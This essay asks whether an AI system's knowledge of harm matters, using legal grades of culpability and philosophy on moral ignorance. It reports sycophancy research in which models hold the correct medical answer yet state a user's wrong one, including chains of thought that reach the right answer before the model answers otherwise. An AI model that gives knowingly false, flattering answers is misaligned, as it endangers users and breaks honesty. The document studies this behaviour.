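# Does It Matter Whether an AI System Knew It Was Doing Harm?

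## What an assessment of harm has to decide

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can cause harm by mistake, or it can cause the same harm when it has information that the act is harmful. For people, this difference matters a great deal. Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call mens rea, as well as a forbidden act, and someone who hurts a stranger by accident usually escapes the blame they would receive for doing it knowingly. Whether the difference should count in the same way for AI systems is a newer question, which became practical once they began to give medical advice and operate computers.

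Suppose two fathers each ask a different medical chatbot how much of a liquid medicine to give their daughters. Each says he is fairly sure it is 10 millilitres and would like to hear that he is right. The correct dose is 5. Both chatbots confirm 10 in identical words, the fathers give that dose, and both girls spend a week in hospital with identical liver injuries. The first chatbot, Assistant A, has the dose wrong. Everything inside it that bears on the dose indicates 10, and it would give that answer to anyone. The second, Assistant B, correctly represents that the dose is 5 and that 10 can injure a child, but it answers 10 because the father wants to hear 10.

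A system "represents" something, in this sense, if it has an internal state that carries information about that thing and the system can use that state in producing its behavior. Whether such a state counts as a belief is disputed.

### How a system can hold one answer and give another

Assistant B is quite possible given how developers build chatbots. A language model is a program that takes some text and computes how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until its predictions improve. This process stores both facts and errors about drug doses in the weights, so training text in which the wrong dose was common could easily produce assistant A.

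A further stage of training turns the predictor into an assistant. People rate sample answers, and the developers adjust the model's weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Since people like to hear that they are right, this can reward agreement as well as accuracy. Researchers call the resulting habit sycophancy. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* reports that Sharma and colleagues found it in five commercial assistants across four kinds of task and concluded that it probably comes from the training. So although assistant B's 5 came from the text it was first trained on, the 10 it outputs may come from this later stage.

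Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, found the two in conflict. They took five models that could match brand names of drugs to generic names almost perfectly, then asked them for text that made sense only if the two names meant different drugs. A typical request was to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is acetaminophen. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied in all 50 cases.

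Those models are old now, and the failure is far from universal. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials on five openly available models. When a user challenged a correct medical answer with a false claim, the models gave way 7% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 0.4% to 14% across models. Placing the verified answer in the model's standing instructions, which are part of the text it processes, lowered the average only to 6.3%.

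A model processes text by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, in successive layers. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect what these activations encode. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) did this in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* for conversations in which a user pushed back after a correction. Their probes distinguished replies that gave in on a factual point from replies that held firm, scoring 0.98 for one model and 0.91 for another on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These scores show that probes can detect when a model gives in, but they don't by themselves show that its activations still encoded the right answer.

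A model's lean towards the user's answer can also grow as it reasons. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used activations at the end of each sentence of reasoning to predict how strongly a model favored the user's wrong answer over the right one. Signs that the model would give in to the user were faint at the start and became clearer as the reasoning went on. A system might therefore resemble assistant B when it receives the question and be closer to assistant A by the time it answers.

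Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and the mismatch is sometimes explicit there. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked Qwen3-32B where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. It chose the right option, C. The scripted user replied, "Are you sure?" In its chain of thought, the model again concluded that the answer was C, but it then answered D. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the reasoning still reached the right conclusion in about half of the cases where the model first switched to a wrong answer. With the reasoning stage turned off, the model switched more often, and that share dropped to roughly 13% and 15%.

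Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, found something similar in small models that read medical images. One model correctly identified two kidneys in a scan. The user then attached a forged prescription with the opposite finding. The model replied that the prescription did not change what the scan showed, but adopted the forged answer in the same reply. It did this in 116 of the 715 cases where it reversed its answer.

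The assistants discussed so far only talk. In current technical usage, an agent is a language model connected to tools. The model writes a command, software carries it out and returns the result as new text, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. As an agent, assistant B could send the order for 10 millilitres straight to a pharmacy, without giving the father a chance to reconsider. It would also leave a log. If the log shows that the agent opened the drug's label a minute before ordering the wrong dose, an investigator can at least establish that the model had received the right dose as input.

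### Five verdicts

Anyone assessing the two dosing cases has to decide how bad the outcome was, whether the act was wrong, whether the assistant deserves blame, who is liable, and how likely each assistant is to do harm again. The discovery that B had the right dose all along could change some of these judgments but not others.

Whether the system knew it was doing harm should not affect the assessment of how much harm it did. Harm is a setback to someone's interests, regardless of the state of mind of whatever caused it, and by that definition the two girls were harmed equally. The second family may also have been deceived, but that concerns how B treated the father, so it belongs in the assessment of how wrong the act was.

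People find it hard to separate the severity of a harm from the intent behind it. Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, gave stories of accidental and intentional harm to 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal attorneys and 64 people without legal training. All three groups rated equivalent injuries as more severe when the character had meant to inflict them. The researchers concluded that the judges and attorneys were less biased because they rated accidental harm as less severe than the laypeople did. But their ratings of intentional harm matched the laypeople's, so the gap between the two ratings was, if anything, wider among the professionals. An assessor would do well to grade the girl's injury before reading about what was going on inside the chatbot.

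Philosophers disagree about what makes an act wrong. In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, Graham imagines a woman who flips a light switch to help someone find a wallet. All her evidence indicates that this will only turn on the light, but the switch sets off a bomb that kills twenty people. Objectivists hold that wrongness depends entirely on how the world is, so she acted wrongly. Subjectivists hold that it depends entirely on how the world looks from her perspective, so she did not. Ecumenists hold that both count. B's answer looks wrong on all three views, so the disagreement is over A's. An objectivist will call A's answer wrong too, but will add that wrongdoing can be blameless, as when someone leaves a cloakroom with a stranger's identical jacket. A subjectivist has to say whether the agent's beliefs or its evidence should count, since A may have ended up with 10 despite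 having good sources on the dose in its training text.

An assessment must also consider how sure A was. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, discusses the philosopher Frank Jackson's case of a physician treating a minor skin complaint. One drug will relieve it. Of two others, one will cure it completely and one will kill the patient, and the physician cannot tell which is which. One of those two is the best drug available, but it seems plain that she should prescribe neither. Mason argues that the right act is the one a reasonable agent would choose given the uncertainty. By that standard, if A's training had left the dose in doubt, A should have sent the father to a pharmacist, and its sincere answer of 10 was the wrong thing to say even before anyone knew the result.

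Culpability is how much blame an agent deserves for what it did, as distinct from how bad the result was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses an example to explain how culpability is linked to awareness. John presses a wall button, which starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems blameless, unless his ignorance is his own fault, for example because he ignored a warning sign above the button. A resembles this John, except that it ignored no warning sign. Its developers chose what it learned from, so any fault for its ignorance probably lies with them. B resembles a John who saw Mary standing there. Besides awareness, blame requires control over one's actions, and it is uncertain whether a chatbot can deserve blame at all.

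People also separate blame from wrongness in everyday judgment. *Moral judgment as information processing* reviews the psychologist Fiery Cushman's model, in which people judge wrongness by what the agent believed and wanted, and blame by those beliefs and desires together with what happened. If the father had spilled the spoon, people would have judged B's answer just as wrong but blamed B less for it.

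Liability, the legal duty to answer for a harm by punishment or compensation, can ignore the system's internal state. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, cites a Canadian tribunal that held an airline liable for information its chatbot had made up. On Rane's reading, what lay behind the chatbot's words made no difference, because customers had reasonably taken them as true. By the same logic, the companies behind A and B owe the same compensation for the same statement. Criminal punishment is harder because it usually requires a state of mind, and someone has to decide whose state of mind counts.

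Whether or not it affects blame, what B held matters a good deal to the risk of further harm. A will give the wrong dose of this medicine to every parent who asks, including those with no opinion. B will give it mostly to parents who already favor the wrong dose, but it may make the same kind of error with any other drug, and some users will influence it more than others. In the trials by Ping and colleagues, the odds that a model would abandon a correct answer were 2.6 times as high when the challenger claimed to be a physician as when the challenger was a layperson. It isn't obvious which assistant is more dangerous, but they need different fixes. When Chen and colleagues told their models that they could refuse and prompted them to recall the relevant facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o turned down 94% of the illogical requests. A prompt of that kind might work for B, but it wouldn't help A,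 which has no correct dose to recall.

### Three meanings of "it knew"

In the dosing case, "B knew" means that B represented the facts that made its answer harmful. The same words could mean that B represented the answer as forbidden, or as morally wrong.

American insanity law has had to distinguish these kinds of understanding, because mental illness may destroy one and spare another. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kahler v. Kansas* (2020) gives the example of a defendant who did not understand what a gun does. Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent, as SCOTUSblog reports, describes one who shot a person he believed was a dog. Neither understood the facts of what he was doing. Kagan also describes a man who knows he is killing a human being but thinks it right, under the delusion that God has ordained the sacrifice. Some states would ask whether he could tell that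 his act was immoral, others whether he could tell that it was illegal. A killer who knew the law but believed himself justified could have a defense under the first test but not the second. In Kansas, whose rule the Court upheld, mental illness can lead to an acquittal only if it prevented the defendant from forming the intent the crime requires, so the man with the delusion has no defense.

Each kind of knowledge can also occur alone in a medical assistant:

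- **The facts.** The assistant represents that 10 millilitres can injure the girl. Its instructions contain no rule on the subject, and nothing in it classes the answer as wrong. This is B.
- **The prohibition.** A hospital has instructed the assistant never to state a dose for a child. The assistant has the dose wrong, as A does, and answers 10. It represents that the answer breaks the instruction, while representing the dose as safe and the instruction as a formality.
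- **The moral wrongness.** A trusted doctor has left a note in the file that it would be wrong to answer this father. The note gives no reason, and no rule forbids an answer. The assistant represents answering as wrong, on the doctor's word, without any information about what harm would follow.

Philosophers disagree about which of these blame requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some think the agent need only have been aware of the features that make the act wrong, such as the injury to Mary, while others think the agent must have been aware that the act was wrong.

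The three also differ in how easily an investigator could find them. The sycophancy experiments show that models can hold a correct answer while giving another. That is less than B's full knowledge of the facts, because a model can have the right dose without representing what the wrong one would do to a child. Evidence of a prohibition is often easy to get, because the instruction is in the text the model received. There is no comparable record for moral wrongness. A chatbot that can explain at length why one should not mislead a parent may not have had any such reasoning active when it told the father 10.

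## How criminal law grades what an offender knew

Criminal courts have long had to decide how much an offender must have known, and about what. Most American states now do this with a scale from the *Model Penal Code*. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, published this draft criminal code in 1962 for legislatures to copy. Before then, according to *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011), the law used many confusingly overlapping terms. It was often unclear whether a jury should ask what the defendant had actually been thinking or what most people would have thought in the defendant's place. The Institute cut the terms down to four: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. By 1983, 36 states had largely replaced their old criminal codes with versions of the new one. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), the provisions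 on culpability have influenced American criminal law more than any other part of the Code.

### One chemical release at every grade

Section 2.02 of the Code sets out the scale and applies it separately to each element of an offense. An element is something the prosecutor has to prove, which may be the conduct itself, a surrounding circumstance (the goods were stolen) or a result (someone died).

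Suppose the manager of a chemical plant opens a valve and vents a tank of chlorine. The gas drifts into a nearby cottage and kills a man sleeping there. The offense she has committed depends on her state of mind about his death.

She acts purposely if his death was her "conscious object". Perhaps he was blackmailing her. This is murder.

She acts knowingly if she is aware that his death is practically certain. In this version, she has nothing against the man and only wants the tank empty before an inspection, but she understands that the gas will almost certainly kill him. She would be relieved to hear that he was away that night. This is also murder, because the Code puts purposeful and knowing killings in the same offense, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, according to *§ 31.10 Criminal Homicide*. Shen and colleagues' example of a knowing killer is someone who shoots a bird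 by firing through a person.

She acts recklessly if she consciously disregards a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" that someone will die. Here she has seen a forecast that the wind may turn toward the cottage, and she vents the tank anyway to avoid a disposal fee. This is usually manslaughter. The Code sets no minimum probability for a substantial risk. *The Language of Mens Rea* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2014) cites a Colorado decision about someone who loads one bullet into a revolver, points it at another person's head and pulls the trigger. The court considered that risk substantial, although the chance of death is at most one in six.

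Even a high risk can be justifiable. If venting the tank was the only way to stop it from exploding over a town, she might not be reckless. But a reckless killing becomes murder if it shows extreme indifference to human life, as it might if she had opened the valve to win a bet.

She acts negligently if she should have been aware of such a risk and wasn't. She never thinks about the wind, although any competent manager would have checked it. Her failure has to be a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. Her crime is then negligent homicide. Manslaughter is a second-degree felony and negligent homicide a third-degree felony, according to the text of the Code reproduced by H2O, a library of free legal casebooks. The ordinary maximum sentences under the Code are ten years for manslaughter and five for negligent homicide.

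Finally, suppose a supplier had put chlorine in a tank certified as nitrogen, and she had no reason to doubt the certificate. She has committed no homicide. An environmental statute might still let a court fine her for the release, whatever she knew or should have known. This is strict liability, which is outside the scale because the prosecutor doesn't have to prove any grade. The drafters reserved it mainly for minor offenses called violations. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* likewise requires one of the four states of mind for murder, felonies and misdemeanors, but none for violations.

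If the gas had drifted over a whole town, the manager could also face a charge of "causing catastrophe". Ginther and colleagues note that the Code makes this a second-degree felony if she caused it purposely or knowingly and a third-degree felony if she was reckless. They think the drafters should have put extreme recklessness in the higher grade too.

Proof of a higher grade always satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so a manager who was certain the man would die can still be convicted of reckless manslaughter. If a statute doesn't specify a state of mind, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness, so the usual minimum is some awareness of the risk.

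The scale applies separately to each element of an offense, so a person can act knowingly with respect to one element but not another. Assistant B is the chatbot that confirmed a dose of 10 millilitres while representing that the right dose was 5. A human pharmacist in its place would be aware that 10 is the wrong dose, so he would act knowingly with respect to that circumstance. He would also be aware that 10 can injure a child, but unless he thought injury practically certain, he would be only reckless about that result. A pharmacist in assistant A's place, who sincerely believes that the right dose is 10, is at most negligent, and whether he is negligent depends on how badly he failed to check.

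### Suspecting a fact and avoiding proof

Suppose a statute makes it a crime to knowingly release hazardous waste, and the manager strongly suspects that some unlabelled drums contain it. She cancels the laboratory test to avoid finding out, then empties the drums into a river. Courts call this willful blindness and often treat it as knowledge.

The leading American case, the Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), was a civil dispute about deep fryers, but the justices took the doctrine of willful blindness from criminal law. SEB, a French company, had a US patent on a fryer whose outside stayed cool. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Says Willful Blindness Can Satisfy Knowledge Requirement*, a Hong Kong manufacturer called Pentalpha bought one and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then got a US patent attorney's opinion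 that it was free to use the design, without telling the attorney it had copied SEB's fryer. Pentalpha was liable for inducing others to infringe the patent only if it knew that their acts would infringe a patent.

A lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference to a known risk" as enough. The Supreme Court rejected that standard as too weak. A summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.*, gives the two conditions that the Court set instead:

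1. The defendant must actually believe that there is a high probability that the fact exists.
2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

The Court found enough evidence that Pentalpha had met both requirements, so SEB still won. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that willful blindness is not knowledge and that the Court had not given a convincing reason for treating it as a substitute.

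Under the Code's broader rule, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not. The rule does not require deliberate avoidance. Both rules give the same result for the manager who cancelled the test. If nobody had ever planned a test and she had emptied the drums while strongly suspecting what was in them, she would count as knowing under the Code but probably not under *Global-Tech*, because she would have done nothing to keep herself ignorant.

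### Where English law draws the lines

To prove murder in English law, the prosecution must show an intention to kill or to cause serious injury. Knowledge is not a separate grade, so judges have had to decide how to treat people who foresee a death without wanting it. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a man had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The trial judge told jurors they could infer intent if the father had realized there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that this direction blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. A jury may find intention in such a case only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant appreciated that it was.

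The manager who wanted the tank empty before the inspection could therefore be guilty of murder in England as well. American jurors would find that she acted knowingly, while English jurors could find that she intended the death. Lawyers still argue about whether English jurors would have to find this.

*R v G* (2003) dealt with the lower boundary of recklessness. Two boys, aged 11 and 12, set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the fire to burn itself out. It spread and did about £1 million of damage. Under a rule from 1981, a person could be reckless for failing to think about a risk that would be obvious to an ordinary adult, and the jury convicted the boys of arson. The House of Lords abandoned that rule and quashed the convictions. To be reckless, a defendant must now be aware of the risk, and taking it must be unreasonable given the circumstances the defendant knows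 about.

So the manager is not reckless in either country if she never thought about the wind. England has no general offense of negligent homicide, but a jury there could convict her of manslaughter if it found her negligence gross enough.

### Knowing the facts, the rules and the wrong

Almost everything on this scale concerns facts. Under the Code, a prosecutor need not prove that defendants knew, or even should have known, that their conduct was an offense, unless the law defining the offense requires it.

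A mistake about the facts is a defense if it rules out the state of mind that the offense requires. If the manager believed she was venting nitrogen, she did not knowingly kill anyone. This is true even if her belief was unreasonable, although she could then be guilty of negligent homicide. The mistake does not fully excuse her if what she thought she was doing was also a crime. If she believed the tank held an irritant that would only make the man ill, a court could convict her at the grade of that lesser offense.

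A mistake about the law is usually no defense. A manager who knows she is releasing chlorine but believes no rule forbids it is in the same position as one who has read the statute. The Code makes narrow exceptions. She has a defense if nobody had published the statute or otherwise made it reasonably available, or if she reasonably relied on an official statement of the law, such as a court decision or a permit, that later proved wrong. She must prove either defense herself, and the exceptions do not cover advice from her own lawyer.

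A belief that one has permission is harder to classify, because permission is a matter of law that can be treated like a fact. *Ruan v. United States* (2022) concerned two doctors convicted of unlawfully prescribing opioids and other controlled drugs. Federal law forbids anyone to dispense such drugs "except as authorized", and a doctor's prescription is authorized only if it serves a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of practice. The government wanted to judge doctors by what was objectively reasonable. The Supreme Court held that once a defendant produces evidence of authorization, the prosecutor must prove that the defendant knew the prescription was unauthorized or intended it to be. It reasoned that authorization separates a doctor's ordinary work from drug dealing. Whether the doctor's claimed belief was reasonable still matters as evidence, because jurors are less likely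 to accept that anyone really held an absurd one.

Knowledge of a prohibition can therefore decide guilt, but only when lack of authorization is part of the crime and the statute requires the offender to know it was lacking. If the law forbade anyone to "knowingly release chlorine without authorization", a court following *Ruan* might well acquit a manager who mistakenly thought her permit covered the release. If the law only forbade knowingly releasing chlorine, her mistake would not usually be a defense.

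Knowledge that an act is *wrong* matters chiefly in the insanity defense. The traditional test comes from the case of Daniel M'Naghten, who in 1843 shot and killed the British prime minister's private secretary under the delusion that the governing party was persecuting him. The jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity. After a public outcry, the House of Lords asked the country's senior judges to state the law. They answered that the defense requires that the defendant, because of a defect of reason caused by disease of the mind, either did not know the nature and quality of the act or did not know it was wrong.

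English courts take "wrong" here to mean illegal. In *R v Windle* (1952), a man with a mental illness had killed his suicidal wife with about a hundred aspirin tablets and told the police he supposed they would hang him for it. The courts refused him the defense because this remark showed he knew his act was a crime. Even in the American states that ask about moral wrongness instead, the test excuses only people whose illness prevented them from understanding that the act was wrong. A healthy defendant who thinks a killing is morally right has no defense on that ground.

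### Can ordinary people apply the grades?

Jurors have to apply these distinctions, and the scale's drafters had little evidence that they could. Shen and colleagues tested it with 30 short stories in which a man called John causes some harm, ranging from spilling coffee on junk mail to killing someone. Each story had five versions, one for each grade and one in which John was blameless. The versions differed only in the middle sentence, which described his state of mind. In one version John might be "practically certain" that the harm would occur, and in another "aware there is a substantial risk". Nine criminal law professors checked the stories and classified 84% of them as the researchers had intended.

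In all, 1,326 people took part. In the main experiments, each person read only one version of every story, so nobody could compare two versions of the same events, unlike participants in some earlier studies. Some rated how much John deserved punishment, from 0 to 9. A separate group of 201 people had to identify his state of mind with the legal definitions in front of them.

People reliably punished purpose most, negligence less, and blameless accidents least, but they did not reliably punish knowledge more than recklessness. Punishment ratings for the two differed significantly in only 6 of the 30 stories, and in one of those the reckless John received more punishment. Reading the legal definitions first made no difference.

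One possible explanation was that people could not tell a knowing John from a reckless one. Another was that they saw the difference but did not care about it. To test these, Ginther and colleagues ran three more experiments with 1,613 new participants. In the first, they simplified the definitions. In the second, they varied the phrases that signalled each state of mind, and participants recognized recklessness between 39% and 54% of the time, depending on the phrase. In the third, they rewrote the reckless phrases, and accuracy for recklessness rose to 59%.

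The table shows how often participants in the 2011 study correctly identified each state of mind, where guessing would have scored 20%. It also shows how much punishment participants in the first of the 2014 experiments gave for each one.

| John's state of mind | Identified correctly (2011) | Average punishment, 0 to 9 (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 78% | 5.7 |
| Knowledge | 50% | 4.9 |
| Recklessness | 40% | 4.8 |
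| Negligence | 48% | 3.4 |
| Blameless | 88% | 1.4 |

The better wording did not widen the gap in punishment between knowledge and recklessness. Ginther and colleagues concluded that people can learn to see the distinction but typically see no corresponding difference in culpability. The claim about culpability seems well supported, but the claim that people can learn the distinction is a little weaker, because part of the improvement came from changing what John believed. When the researchers replaced "realizes it is very likely" with "realizes there is some risk", accuracy for that phrase rose from 42% to 70%. The new phrase made John less certain, and so easier to tell apart from someone who knew.

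Both studies concerned John's state of mind about a harmful result, not about an existing fact, and both told participants what that state of mind was. Real jurors have to infer it from what a defendant did while hearing conflicting accounts from the lawyers, although they can also discuss it with one another. A more encouraging follow-up, *Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018), found that Americans eligible for jury service could, with little or no training, apply the scale largely as its drafters assumed. But they tended to think recklessness was enough for punishment where legislatures and courts usually require knowledge.

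Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*, studied the same boundary by scanning the brains of 40 people as they decided whether to carry a suitcase through a checkpoint. On each trial, participants saw between one and five suitcases, exactly one of which held contraband, and decided whether to carry one chosen at random. When there was one suitcase, they knew it contained contraband, and when there were five, they were aware of a 20% risk. The researchers then trained a program to distinguish these two situations using only the scans.

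For the 20 participants who learned their chance of being searched before they saw the suitcases, the program was right 71% of the time. For the 20 who saw the suitcases first, it was right only 32% of the time, which is worse than chance. Even in the first group, it could not reliably distinguish one suitcase from two, where the risk was 50%. Vilares and colleagues suggest that the boundary may be more of a continuum. That fits the definitions, since "practically certain" and "substantial" differ in degree.

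A court could learn little more than that from the study. The samples were small, and defendants' brains are not scanned while they commit crimes. The program also depended on labels that the researchers had assigned by common sense, assuming that a person offered a single suitcase knows what is in it. *Neuroscience and the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Categories*, an essay responding to claims about the study's importance, questions whether the study produced any legally significant finding.

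### Using a scale with a weak line

People find the line between knowing and reckless conduct the hardest to apply, and it can carry the largest consequences. In Colorado in 2011, according to Shen and colleagues, a knowing killing carried a mandatory 16 to 48 years in prison. A reckless killing normally carried two to six years, and the judge could give probation instead. The minimum for a knowing killing was therefore ten years longer than the normal maximum for a reckless one. If jurors cannot apply the distinction consistently, defendants who did much the same thing may receive very different sentences.

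Shen and colleagues suggest clearer jury instructions or, if those fail, merging the two grades, at least for homicide. They also give reasons to keep the grades separate. A separate grade of recklessness gives jurors room to compromise and may make them less willing to punish mere bad judgment as a crime. Popular intuitions also do not settle what the law should be. People who would punish an act with a 20% risk of death the same as one that is almost certain to kill may be overlooking something important, since the second act is about five times as likely to kill.

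The difficulty in applying the scale to an AI system is mostly with results. Two careful assessors could easily disagree about whether the system represented a harm as "practically certain" or as a "substantial risk", so little should depend on which label they choose. It would be better to record how likely the system represented the harm to be, where the evidence allows an estimate. Whether the system was aiming at the harm and whether it represented the risk at all are more reliable distinctions, since participants punished purpose more than knowledge, and recklessness more than negligence. An assessor should also say which element the knowledge concerned, such as the wrong dose or the injury.

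## Whether knowing makes an act more blameworthy

Criminal law punishes people who cause a death knowingly more severely than people who cause one negligently, but it punishes both. Some philosophers object that someone who does wrong without realizing it deserves no blame unless the ignorance results from something they did knowingly. Others think people can fully deserve blame for acts they sincerely believed were right.

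Both sides usually write about awareness rather than knowledge, and by ignorance they mean the lack of a true belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* gives a reason for this. A man who correctly believes he is doing wrong is not excused just because his belief is too poorly supported to count as knowledge.

### The argument that blame begins with a knowing wrong

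The philosopher Gideon Rosen starts from a simple kind of case. Anne spoons what she takes to be sugar into Bill's coffee. It is cyanide, and it poisons him. If Anne was not at fault for thinking it was sugar, she does not seem to be to blame for poisoning Bill. Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, rejects much of what Rosen infers from this, but sets out his reasoning carefully. It goes roughly as follows:

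1. Every wrong act or omission is either a case of clear-eyed akrasia or done from ignorance. Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgment. In the clear-eyed kind, the agent is fully aware at the time of having most reason to do something else.
2. Someone who does wrong from ignorance is to blame for it only if they are to blame for being ignorant.
3. People cannot choose their beliefs directly. They are to blame for ignorance only if it came from an earlier failure to take a precaution they ought to have taken, such as asking a question, making a note or stopping to think.
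4. They must also be to blame for that earlier failure, which was itself either akratic or done from ignorance. If they failed from ignorance, the same questions arise about a still earlier failure.
5. So whenever someone is to blame, there is a clear-eyed akratic act somewhere in the history of what they did. If there isn't one, they are blameless.

"Our first sin must be a knowing sin", Rosen wrote in 2004, in a passage that *Complex Akrasia and Blameworthiness* quotes.

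In Rosen's example, a surgeon orders type A blood for a patient who has type B because she forgot to double-check the chart. Checking never crossed her mind, so she did not knowingly skip it. If she tends to forget charts, she should have asked someone beforehand to remind her, and she might be to blame for knowingly failing to do that. If nobody could have foreseen the lapse, Rosen considers her blameless, even if the patient dies.

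Michael Zimmerman has defended a similar view since the 1990s. In a review of Zimmerman's 2022 book *Ignorance and Moral Responsibility*, Robichaud (2025) reports that Zimmerman himself calls the view "pretty radical". Zimmerman is stricter than Rosen in one way. For blame to carry forward from an earlier act, he requires that the agent actually foresaw the risk of later doing wrong unwittingly, while Rosen may require only that the agent could have foreseen it. But Rosen draws the more skeptical conclusion. He thinks we can never be sure that a wrong act was akratic, and so can never know that anyone is to blame for anything.

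The argument works best for mistakes like Anne's. It also explains why we look at the earlier actions of people who did not know what they were doing. A man who wrecks his hotel room while high on a drug may be to blame for the damage because he is to blame for taking the drug.

Ignorance is a much weaker excuse when the agent is merely unsure. In a variant of the coffee case, Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that the powder is cyanide, and puts it in Bob's cup anyway. She is ignorant by the usual definition, because she doesn't believe the powder is cyanide, but she is obviously to blame for poisoning him. Harman, developing an objection by Alexander Guerrero, concludes that ignorance as such does not excuse anyone, and that at most a false belief does. Rosen later accepted that ignorance is no excuse in cases like Alice's.

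This also undermines his treatment of forgetting. Suppose a doctor prescribes an antibiotic without checking the chart for allergies, and the patient dies. If anyone had asked, she would have said that a doctor should always check the chart. She has no false belief that could excuse her, so Rosen needs some other reason to call her blameless.

The difference between Anne and Alice matters for the wrong dose too. A human pharmacist in assistant A's place is like Anne if he is confident the dose is 10 millilitres. If he has doubts and confirms it anyway, he is more like Alice, and he can deserve blame even if he never believed the dose was wrong.

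### People who think they are doing right

Rosen applies the same reasoning to people who know all the facts but have false moral beliefs. He imagines a slaveholder in the ancient world, where slaves were usually captives taken in battle. Everyone agreed that being a slave was dreadful, but nobody suggested that owning one was wrong. Rosen concludes that the slaveholder is blameless, because nobody has given him an argument against slavery and he thinks about morality as much as most people do.

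If that is right, many other people are blameless too. Harman's examples include an American father in the 1950s who saves for his sons' college education but not his daughter's, and a man raised in a Mafia family who kills a shopkeeper for refusing to pay for protection. Each sincerely thinks he is acting permissibly, and formed his views no more carelessly than an ordinary person does. Harman finds it very implausible that none of them is to blame.

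One way to resist the conclusion is to deny that such people were careful. In *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, FitzPatrick (2008) discusses a ruthless businessman who has persuaded himself that he is only being aggressive. As Harman reports the argument, the businessman must have formed this opinion badly, perhaps through arrogance or laziness, and we can blame him for that even if he never knowingly avoided the question. Michele Moody-Adams similarly argues that people who profit from an injustice often avoid finding out that it is one. This resembles willful blindness in criminal law, except that these people may not realize they are avoiding anything.

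That surely describes many real cases, but Harman doubts that it describes every case. People can listen to every side of a moral question, think hard about it and still get it wrong. She imagines the businessman arguing at length with his brother, who disapproves of him, and still holding the same false view afterward.

Her own account builds on the work of Nomy Arpaly, who thinks people are to blame when they act wrongly because they care too little about what matters morally, such as other people's suffering. Someone can care too little about these things while wanting very much to be a moral person, as the slaveholder may. Philosophers call this a quality-of-will view. *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue* (2007) illustrates the corresponding view of praise with Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in Jim, an escaped slave, but helps him instead. Arpaly thinks Huck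 deserves praise anyway, because he responds to what makes helping Jim right.

Harman adds that people have a duty to believe the moral truths that bear on their actions. Failing to see that slavery is wrong can be a way of caring too little about the people one enslaves.

Her most effective point is that someone could excuse Anne without excusing the slaveholder. Anne doesn't know any of the facts that make her act wrong, whereas the slaveholder knows he is enslaving people and lacks only the belief that this is wrong. To excuse both, Rosen has to assume that moral ignorance is an excuse, which is the point in dispute.

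Harman accepts the uncomfortable consequence of her view that people raised with terrible values may have had the bad luck to become worse people, and can be to blame even for beliefs that their evidence supported. Her paper contains little to change the mind of anyone who shares Rosen's sense that this is unfair. She acknowledges that the main support for her proposal is that it fits the judgment that people like the Mafia killer are to blame.

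Most people appear to share that judgment. A post on OUPblog describes surveys by David Faraci and a colleague about JoJo, a standard example in philosophy. JoJo's father, a brutal dictator, brings him up to think that cruelty is acceptable. Participants thought JoJo's moral ignorance made him only slightly less blameworthy. A survey can't show that they were right, but accepting Rosen's view would mean giving up more of what we ordinarily think.

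The dispute affects which kind of knowledge an assessor has to look for. Suppose a human pharmacist in assistant B's place knows that 10 millilitres can injure the girl, but confirms the dose to please her father and sincerely sees nothing wrong with doing so. On Harman's view, knowing the danger is enough to make the pharmacist blameworthy. On Rosen's view, he has an excuse unless he is to blame for failing to see that confirming the dose is wrong.

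### Blame for forgetting

Some people cause harm even though they care a great deal and have no false moral beliefs. In *Who Knew?* (2009), the philosopher George Sher describes Alessandra, who leaves the family dog in her car on a hot day while she collects her children from school. She expects to be gone a few minutes, but a dispute about the children's behavior takes several hours, and by the time she remembers the dog, it is unconscious.

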